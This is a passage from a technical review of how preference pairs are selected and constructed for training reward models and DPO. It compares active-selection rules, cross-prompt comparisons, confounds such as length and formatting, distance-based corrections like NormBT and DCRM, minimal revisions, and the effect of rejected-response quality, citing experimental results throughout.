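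With the same number of labels, both versions of D-optimal selection did better than the other rules, and their results varied less. The paper plots learning curves but gives no single figure for the labels saved. D-optimal selection also improved with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Smaller batches allow more frequent retraining, which makes the predictions used by the rule more accurate, and they tend to contain fewer near-duplicates.

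In a two-dimensional demonstration where the true reward had two peaks, each rule chose 200 comparisons a round for four rounds. Entropy sampling compared points with similar rewards, while maximum-difference selection compared extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection spread its comparisons widely and often compared several points with the same one. Shen and colleagues argue for moderate gaps between responses because such gaps balance uncertain labels with varied features.

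The benchmark's main weakness is that its labels come from a reward model. A reward model doesn't skim long answers or favour whichever comes first, as human annotators can, so the test leaves out some of the errors that are most common on close pairs.

### Getting every pair in the right order

Zhao and Jun aim only to order every pair correctly, so they argue that standard designs waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear.

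Suppose the plausible range for the gap is 1 to 5 logits for one pair and −0.3 to 0.5 for another. A rule that labels the pair with the most uncertain gap will choose the first pair, because its range is wider. But that whole range is above zero, so the order of those two responses is already settled. The second pair's range includes zero, so more labels could still show which response is better.

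Their design chooses the share of labels for each pair, $\lambda$, to make the following as small as possible:

$$\max_x\;\frac{\sqrt{x^\top\mathcal{I}(\lambda)^{-1}x}}{|w^\top x|}$$

Here $x$ is a pair's feature differences, $w$ is the list of true weights, and $\mathcal{I}(\lambda)$ is the information per label. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated gap, and the denominator is the true gap. To reach the same ratio, a pair 0.5 logits apart therefore needs a standard error ten times smaller than a pair 5 logits apart.

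We can calculate the best shares for the running example when each response has its own score, and compare them with the D-optimal shares from earlier.

| Pair | Gap (logits) | D-optimal share | Share for getting every order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 30% | 75% |
| B and C | 1.5 | 28% | 11% |
| A and C | 2 | 8% | 3% |
| C and D | 3 | 33% | 11% |
| B and D | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| A and D | 5 | 0% | 0% |

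Both columns assume the same Bradley-Terry judges and four responses. If only the order matters, a rough estimate of the gap between C and D is enough, and most of the labels can go to A and B.

The true gaps are unknown, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm estimates them in rounds and drops a pair from its list once the estimated gap is clearly different from zero. They prove that, at any chosen confidence level, the algorithm ends with every pair in the right order. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to the square of the smallest achievable ratio in the formula above. They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any method needs. The squared ratio is at most about 1.2 times the quantity in that limit if no gap exceeds 2 logits, and at most about 19 times if no gap exceeds 5 logits.

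The full algorithm needs many labels. After the main rounds, it collects a new label for every comparison it made in them, because the proof requires pairs chosen without reference to their labels. It also starts with a warm-up, and for 100 pairs with 15 features, the formula for the warm-up's length gives several million labels, whereas the version that Zhao and Jun tested on a problem of that size used 75.

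Their simpler greedy rule avoids all this. It labels the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the plausible range}-|\text{estimated gap}|$$

In the example with two ranges, the wide one scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the narrow one scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the greedy rule chooses the narrow one. Zhao and Jun compare this rule with one based only on width, for $d$ unrelated pairs of which one has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have gaps of 1. The width rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps labelling all the pairs until it has resolved the closest one. The greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule 200, before constants and logarithms.

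On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, choosing pairs with the greedy rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out labels than five alternatives did, averaged over 50 runs with batches of 50 labels. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. These results seem to conflict with Shen and colleagues', but the two papers may have tested different rules. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to their D-optimal baseline not using the labels it collects, although their formula for it includes the current estimates. Shen and colleagues' version does use the labels, through $\hat p$.

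Zhao and Jun also tested best-of-8 selection. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses, the trained reward model chose one, and two larger reward models judged the choice. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives under both judges at three labelling budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its lead was largest over a method that labels the first sufficiently uncertain pair it finds, and smaller over D-optimal selection.

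A synthetic test of the full algorithm shows why a small predicted gap isn't enough reason to label a pair. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small gaps and differed in similar ways. Entropy sampling concentrated on these, so the labels gave little information about the features that mattered for the other 60. It left the order of more pairs uncertain than any other method, including random choice.

Ranking every pair correctly is also demanding. A pair 0.05 logits apart needs about 94 times as many labels as A and B if we compare its two responses directly, but ranking them wrongly would do almost no harm. For best-of-N sampling, the order of two bad responses doesn't matter. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) is about finding the best option for each kind of prompt. It samples pairs in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the preference rate,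 so a pair with a 50% rate gets 2.8 times as many labels as one with a 90% rate. In the running example, 43% of the labels would go to A and B, the two worst responses.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Everything so far assumes that both responses answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues, who recommend comparing responses across prompts, point out that the Bradley-Terry model does not require the prompts to match.

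Responses to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than responses to the same prompt, because average quality also varies between prompts. For example, suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 logit within each prompt, and the prompt averages also have a standard deviation of 1 logit. Two responses to the same prompt then differ by 1.1 logits on average, and two responses to different prompts by 1.6. Judges would label about 73% of same-prompt pairs and 78% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts never lowers expected accuracy if quality has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution for each prompt and judges' accuracy rises with the quality gap, but more slowly as the gap widens.

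They tested the idea with 40,000 pairs, two datasets and six language models, and used the resulting reward models to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts led to better choices. The test involved only responses to the same prompt, so the reward models hadn't merely learned which prompts tend to get good answers.

Comparing responses across prompts helped more when the same-prompt responses were similar. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often produced a nearly useless reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons made much less difference but did no clear harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had average gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which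 suggests that ordinary sampling often produces pairs that are too close.

Shen and colleagues also found that comparing responses across prompts helped all eight of their selection rules, and helped entropy sampling the most. One likely reason is that two responses with nearly equal scores often have similar features if they answer the same prompt, but can have very different features if one is a recipe and the other is a piece of code.

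In both papers a reward model supplied the labels. A reward model can compare any two responses because it gives each one a number, but a person may have no stable opinion about whether the recipe in that example answers its prompt better than the code answers its own. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a single scale of quality across prompts. They think this is reasonable when two prompts differ by a word that doesn't change the meaning, but are less certain when the reward changes sharply from one prompt to the next.

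The advantage would disappear with a fairly small loss of accuracy. In the example with 73% and 78%, it is gone if comparing across prompts makes every gap look about 30% smaller to judges. None of these experiments measured whether the reduction is larger or smaller than that for people.

### When random choice does as well

Random selection is often hard to beat. Gleave and Irving tested active learning on human comparisons of summaries, using a reward model with 417 million parameters. For each of 4,096 labels, a rule picked one comparison from 16 random candidates. Neither entropy sampling nor two rules based on an ensemble of reward models did better than random selection.

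Gleave and Irving suspected that entropy sampling had mostly found pairs on which people's judgements were noisy. The ensemble should have avoided this, but its members all started from the same pretrained language model and made similar mistakes. When they replaced the human labels with labels from a known model, the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They also note that fixed pools may contain few informative pairs, so active learning could work better than it did in their test. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that a similar ensemble helped in about three quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks.

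More recent results are also mixed. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection beat random choice with three ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, including an ensemble. It did not beat random choice with the paper's own method or with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for selecting wide pairs during DPO training. The rule chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, it gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help prevent collapses. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model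 was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points, with huge variation between runs, while the rule left the score almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result is little evidence about D-optimal selection or near-ties.

The strongest evidence on the other side is *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model and its reward model together, updating both after every 64 choices. They used an ensemble of output layers to estimate the reward model's uncertainty and help choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched conventional training on 200,000. Pair selection alone doesn't explain the tenfold reduction, because the conventional system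 also collected all its labels before updating the language model, and the new system included a change that kept training stable. The team simulated the judges with a larger reward model whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which favours any rule built on that formula.

Shen and colleagues, like Zhao and Jun, kept their embeddings fixed and trained only a small network or a single layer on top. Gleave and Irving retrained the whole language model, so the features could shift after each batch and make earlier uncertainty estimates unreliable. This may explain part of the difference, but it can't be the deciding factor, since Asghari and colleagues also updated the whole network.

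Whether selecting pairs is worthwhile also depends on who labels them. When a model judge labels a pair in seconds, a twentyfold increase in computing time can easily cost more than the labels it saves. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 human comparisons at five minutes each take more than four years of full-time work, so even a modest reduction in labels would pay for a lot of computation.

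## Quality gap and overall difference between responses

Two pairs can have the same quality gap and still teach a reward model very different things. In the running example, C is 2 logits better than A. C could be a copy of A with one error corrected, or a new answer that is also longer, friendlier and formatted as a list. Judges might prefer C 88% of the time in both cases.

### Credit for the wrong difference

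A label shows which response won, but not which difference decided it. Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, correctness and length. Judges care only about correctness, which is worth 2 logits. In every training pair, one response is correct and the other isn't, and the correct one is also three units longer. If $w_c$ and $w_l$ are the weights on correctness and length, any weights with

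$$w_c+3w_l=2$$

predict the labels perfectly well.

Each training update changes the weights in proportion to the feature differences, which are 1 for correctness and 3 for length. If both weights start at zero, the model learns weights of 0.2 for correctness and 0.6 for length, so length accounts for 1.8 of the 2 logits. When a correct response is one unit shorter than an incorrect one, this model scores the incorrect one 0.4 higher. If the training pairs had been responses and corrected copies of the same length, the weights would have been 2 for correctness and 0 for length.

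In real data the features are rarely perfectly correlated, so enough labels can separate their effects. In ordinary regression with two features, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. This factor is 1.7 at a correlation of 0.63 and 5.3 at 0.9.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how correlated attributes in training data harm reward models. They used UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness and instruction following, which have a correlation of 0.63. They built training sets with different correlations between the two ratings and labelled every pair with a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction following at ¾. They then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation as the training set and on pairs with a negative correlation.

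| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see accuracy fall by less than 2 points and miss most of the problem. Reinforcement learning can expose the problem later because it pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overvalues. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that adding distracting features to simpler control tasks made behaviour after reinforcement learning drift much further from the reward model's training data.

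Length and format are common confounds in chatbot data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, the structured response won 65.5% of the time. We can't tell from that figure whether people like lists or whether good answers tend to contain them.

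In one study, a language model added length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness to an answer, one feature at a time. The model then rewrote the result without the feature, so that both versions had the same traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, because people liked structured answers too.

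Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the added feature was marked as the worse response. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. People like some of these features, so a developer can't simply penalize all of them. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that the most useful corrections vary between datasets and between reward models.

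### Larger updates for more different responses

Content distance also matters during training, since pairs with more different responses tend to produce larger updates even when the model is equally wrong about them. Xie and colleagues show that for the last layer, which turns a response's representation $h$ into a score, the size of an update is exactly

$$(1-\sigma(d))\;\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

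where $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and $\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$ is the distance between their representations. For the earlier layers, the same expression times a constant gives an upper limit.

Among RewardBench's categories, reasoning had both the smallest distances between the representations of paired responses and the weakest updates. One reasoning pair contains two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor. The correct program checks whether each factor is prime, while the other checks whether the original number is prime. The programs differ by a single letter, so their representations are almost the same.

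Suppose a model wrongly ranks two pairs of responses by 2 points each, and the responses' features are ten times as far apart in one pair as in the other. That pair gets a weight update ten times as large. Its predicted gap changes 100 times as much, at least in the last layer, because the larger weight change is multiplied by a feature difference that is also ten times as large.

The correction, called NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

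$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both pairs in the example then get updates of the same size. The predicted gap of the more distant pair still moves ten times as far, so NormBT reduces the imbalance without removing it.

| Base model and training data | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
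|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

These are accuracies on RewardBench. Over five random seeds with 40,000 training pairs, NormBT improved the average by 1.5 points (± 0.6) and reasoning by 5.2 (± 2.1). In best-of-N sampling, the responses it selected also scored higher under a larger reward model. However, many developers already use gradient clipping, which caps unusually large updates, and this alone raised the first model's reasoning accuracy to 78.0%, a gain about half as large as NormBT's.

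NormBT could make reward models worse when the data is noisier. Two responses may have similar representations because the model fails to represent an important error, or because they are near-duplicates of equal quality. The plain loss gives both kinds of pair small updates, and NormBT enlarges both. Xie and colleagues used curated datasets without equally rated pairs, and warn that near-duplicates in other datasets could amplify noise.

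### Quality gap divided by distance

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a way to tell these cases apart before training. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_w-r_l)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

The scores $r_w$ and $r_l$ come from a separate reward model. The edit distance $e$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The quantity $p$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the starting language model gives the two responses. If two pairs both have a score difference of 2, but $e+p$ is 20 for one and 400 for the other, the closer pair has a DCRM 19 times as high. Near-duplicates of equal quality have a DCRM of about zero.

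They tested the measure on DPO, so the results concern language models trained on the pairs, not separate reward models. Using 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they compared three kinds of dataset:

- Both responses come from the same model, and a reward model picks the best and worst of five.
- The responses come from two different models, and a reward model picks the winner.
- The responses come from two different models, and the stronger model's response always counts as the winner.

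The table gives the results for LLaMA 2 7B. The win rate is against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, and is adjusted for response length.

| Training pairs | Edit distance | DCRM (rescaled) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.6% |
| LLaMA 2's own responses | 427 | 4.5 | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2's responses | 370 | 2.9 | 15.9% |
| Mistral's responses | 526 | 1.6 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, reward model picks | 542 | 1.1 | 14.1% |
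| Gemma 2 and Mistral, Gemma 2 always wins | 542 | 0.4 | 13.3% |

Without the length adjustment, training on the last dataset lowered LLaMA 2's win rate from 10.4% to 9.0%. The model had learned to use emojis, bold text and bullet points, all of which Gemma 2 used more than Mistral did. Emojis made up five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most. Training also hurt LLaMA 2 in mathematics when human solutions were always preferred to its own. The trained model produced repetitive, nonsensical calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

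Across all the datasets and models, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlations were −0.55 for the probability difference alone, −0.51 for edit distance and 0.43 for the score difference. DCRM therefore predicts improvement only slightly better than distance does. On MT-bench, its correlation was just 0.20. The best dataset in the table consisted of the model's own responses, which may help DPO for reasons unrelated to distance.

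In a more direct test, Huang and Goyal selected the pair with the highest DCRM from the existing pools of responses, instead of the pair with the largest score difference. LLaMA 2's win rate rose from 15.5% to 17.4% with Mistral's responses, but hardly changed with LLaMA 2's own. With responses from both Gemma 2 and Mistral, it rose from 14.1% to 16.8%, but this pool was larger than the original dataset, which had only one response from each model. Choosing by score difference from the same larger pool gave 16.2%, so accounting for distance added 0.6 points. For a smaller Llama 3.2 model, it added 2.8 points.

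Selecting pairs by distance alone did not help. Choosing the closest pair of LLaMA 2's own responses, regardless of score, gave a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for DCRM.

### Pairs made by revising one response

A developer can also create close pairs with a clear winner by editing a response. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer with minimal changes. In one case, Llama had counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the count and kept the answer's outline.

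For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote new answers from scratch. The same strong model supplied the preferred response in both datasets, but the new answers differed from Llama's in many more ways. The researchers also built two datasets in which GPT-4 Turbo only chose the preferred response. The table shows the change in Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

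| Training pairs | Shared vocabulary | Change with DPO | Change with the best loss tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and a revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two answers from Llama | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| Llama's answer and a new GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 |

With DPO, revisions did 5.55 points better than new answers by the same writer, which is good evidence that the extra differences did harm. But they did worse than pairs of Llama's own answers, and about the same on a second set of questions. The gain of 7.65 required a different loss, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO controls only the difference between the two. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that when the two responses have similar internal representations, DPO can make the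 preferred one less likely as well. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because it produces scores instead of text.

Later methods narrow the difference further. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) pairs a corrected program with its previous version and changes the DPO loss to focus on the tokens that matter in the faulty version. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor replaces only the passage where the model's reasoning failed. This method trains directly on the replacement and has not yet been compared with a version that uses preference pairs.

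*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reward models. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers so that one attribute at a time gets better or worse. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labeled a tie, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. This discourages the reward model from rewarding irrelevant features such as length or style, and nobody has to list those features.

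With Gemma 2 9B and the Bradley-Terry loss, Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for an earlier method of adding training pairs. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. In a test of its components, training on the single-attribute rewrites without ties did worse than every version with ties. Some of Crome's advantage over the plain loss may come from adding training data written by a strong model and keeping only pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about.

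### Large differences or small ones

All this seems to contradict experimental design, in which large feature differences make a comparison more informative. If the features are right and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the larger updates from distant pairs are correct, though Xie and colleagues treat them as a bias. Suppose we are estimating one weight, half the pairs are ten times as far apart as the rest, and judges are close to evenly split on all of them. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its distance, as NormBT does, would then require 67% more labels than equal weighting for the same precision.

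Experimental design also gives no reason to let irrelevant features correlate with quality. We can compare four sets of pairs in the example where correctness has a true weight of 2 and length has a true weight of 0.

| Pairs | What the labels can determine | Labels needed for the same joint precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response always longer | Only the combination $w_c+3w_l$ | No number is enough |
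| Correct response longer in half, shorter in half | Both weights | 1 |
| Half corrections of equal length, half ties that differ in length | Both weights | 1.3 |
| Only corrections of equal length | Only the weight on correctness | No number is enough |

The most efficient set has large but balanced differences in length, so the effect of correctness can't be attributed to length. Corrections and ties together do nearly as well, which fits the finding that Crome needed both. Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealized version of their single-attribute rewrites, that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features.

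Balancing works only for features that the developer can measure and that vary independently in the available responses. Correct answers may, for instance, be mostly long. A selection rule based on embeddings will also treat a correct program and a faulty one as duplicates if the embeddings miss the faulty line. A minimal revision holds everything else fixed, including features nobody thought of. Judges may also label such pairs more reliably, since their errors about the shared text cancel. But the editor may change more than intended, and adding a missing fact usually makes an answer longer.

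The experiments don't settle whether D-optimal selection or minimal revisions work better. Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal selection worked well, but they used responses from the same models for training and testing, so a feature that correlated with quality in the training data would probably also do so in the test data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results show how misleading such a test can be. None of these studies compares the two methods using the same number of human labels and then tests both on responses where length and quality are no longer correlated.

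A developer can at least check a finished reward model for this problem. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the preferred response to neutralize its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, then measures how much the predicted gap changes and whether the other response now scores higher. If people preferred a response for its accuracy, but removing a list from it reverses the model's ranking, the model has learned to favor formatting over accuracy.

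## The gap in data used to train the language model itself

The best gap between responses can differ for DPO and for a reward model, because DPO trains the language model itself on the pairs. The pairs then serve as examples of writing as well as evidence about what people prefer. For example, a reward model that learns from the pairs to favour lists over accuracy gives bad scores, while a language model trained on the same pairs with DPO starts writing lists.

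### Examples to imitate and to avoid

For one pair, DPO changes the language model's parameters in proportion to

$$\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred (or "chosen") response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are their implicit rewards. The first factor is the same weight as in reward-model training, with implicit rewards in place of scores. The bracket raises the probability of writing the chosen response and lowers the probability of writing the rejected one. Two terrible responses can teach a reward model something true about terrible responses. DPO also pushes the language model to write the better of the two.

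Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) work out where this leads in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the probabilities with which a given response appears as the chosen and as the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

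Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and 10% of the starting model's responses are excellent, 60% decent and 30% poor. The table lists these percentages for three datasets and for the models trained on them.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 10 | 10, 60, 30 | 50, 40, 10 |
| 50, 40, 10 | 5, 25, 70 | 50, 48, 2 |
| 80, 15, 5 | 10, 60, 30 | 80, 15, 5 |

In the first and last rows, the rejected responses come from the starting model, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses exactly. In the middle row, the gap is wider because the rejected responses are much worse. Training on these pairs eliminates most of the poor responses but does not increase the number of excellent ones.

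Pan and colleagues' formula allows a model to become much better than the chosen responses, although they conclude that this is unlikely. For example, suppose a stronger starting model produces 30% excellent, 60% decent and 10% poor responses. If it is trained on chosen responses that are worse than its own (10%, 50% and 40%) and rejected responses that are worse still (3%, 27% and 70%), the formula gives 46% excellent, 51% decent and 3% poor. The share of excellent responses rises because they are more than three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, even though both sets contain few of them.

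### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In a toy experiment, they defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with 3 headings lowered the average to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer 3 headings to 2, it averaged 81 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer 2 headings to 3 lowered the average to 1.1, and training it on pairs in which both responses had 3 headings left the average at about 6.

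They then tried the idea on Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, at the stage just before its preference training. Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as capable as Tülu at that stage, wrote the chosen responses, and the weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Using the original Tülu 3 preference data, which consists of responses written by much larger models and rated by GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

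The larger model's response always counted as the winner, and nobody checked whether it was better. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of these labels, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o didn't help, giving an average of 62.9. DPO can evidently tolerate quite a lot of wrong labels if the winning responses are better on average.

A simplified model explains how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each model is a straight-line classifier, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the ideal one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The useful part of the training signal is

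$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

The useful part of the training signal grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The teachers' mistakes add a misleading part, which does the most harm when it reinforces the student's own mistakes. With many features, unrelated models' mistakes rarely line up this way. A student that is right 80% of the time can therefore usually improve by learning to prefer the labels of a teacher that is right 67% of the time over those of one that is right 60% of the time. If training goes on too long, though, the student starts to learn the teachers' mistakes.

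Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the gap matters, using seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These form 21 pairs, and each pair produced one dataset for training Tülu. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap for a dataset was the difference between its two models' average ratings. Benchmark results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

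The gap didn't accurately predict the gain for two kinds of dataset. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than Tülu, the gain was smaller than predicted. When the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, training made Tülu worse.

Training on those two harmful datasets made both responses less likely. This can happen because DPO controls only how likely the responses are relative to each other. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially damaging when both responses are much better than anything the model would write, because training then steers it away from good behaviour.

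### A better winner or a worse loser

In most datasets, when the gap between two responses is wider, the chosen response is also better. Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. They also started from Tülu 3 8B, and used Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, to score several existing responses to each prompt. For about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, they sorted five responses into tiers from best to worst.

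When the worst response was always the rejected one, choosing responses from progressively better tiers raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever response was rejected. The paper reports that lowering the quality of the rejected response did not consistently help or hurt, which is true across its benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2 with these prompts, however, each worse rejected response gave a slightly better model.

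They then built datasets in which they varied either the quality of the chosen response or the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Scores are in the Skywork model's units, where higher is better.

| What changed | Average chosen score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, wide gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | about 3.5 | 24.3% to 33.0% |
| Better chosen responses, narrower gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | about 1.4 | 21.3% to 28.4% |
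| Worse rejected responses only | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6% to 33.0% |
| Worse rejected responses only | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4% to 29.2% |

Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though the gap more than tripled in one comparison.

None of these datasets consists mainly of near-ties. If the Skywork scores were calibrated in logits, the narrowest average gap, 1.34, would correspond to a 79% preference, which is past the discrimination threshold. The experiment therefore shows that widening an already clear gap adds little, but not what happens when the gap is smaller.

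Pan and colleagues also prove that if the rejected responses always come from the current version of the model in training, and $\beta$ is small, DPO is almost the same as ordinary imitation of the chosen responses. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, imitation had a win rate of 35.8% and this form of DPO had 37.6%. The rejected responses improved along with the model, so the gap between chosen and rejected responses kept shrinking, without visible harm.

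### When the rejected response is too bad

The chosen and rejected responses often come from the model that is about to be trained. A common recipe is to sample five responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and train on the best and the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that going from 5 samples to 200 usually failed to help and sometimes made the trained model worse, even though more samples should give better chosen responses and wider gaps.

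To see why, they treated each prompt's 200 scores as a normal distribution and picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, 84 in all. In the table, the chosen response is always the best one, and only the rejected one varies. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

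| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| 1 SD above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 SD below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| 2 SD below | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |

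Training on very close pairs worked badly for all four models. The Llama instruct model did about equally well with any rejected response from the mean down to two standard deviations below it, while the Mistral instruct model kept improving as the gap widened over that range. All four models did best when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, and somewhat worse when it was the worst response.

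That last drop, 5 points for the Llama instruct model, is puzzlingly large. In a normal distribution, the worst of 200 responses is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the gap is only slightly wider than in the row above. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because training on the best and worst responses reached the lowest loss of the six datasets whose losses they recorded. The worst responses may also be bad in unusual ways, such as being garbled or cut off. A model could learn to avoid those failures without learning much about what separates a good answer from a mediocre one.

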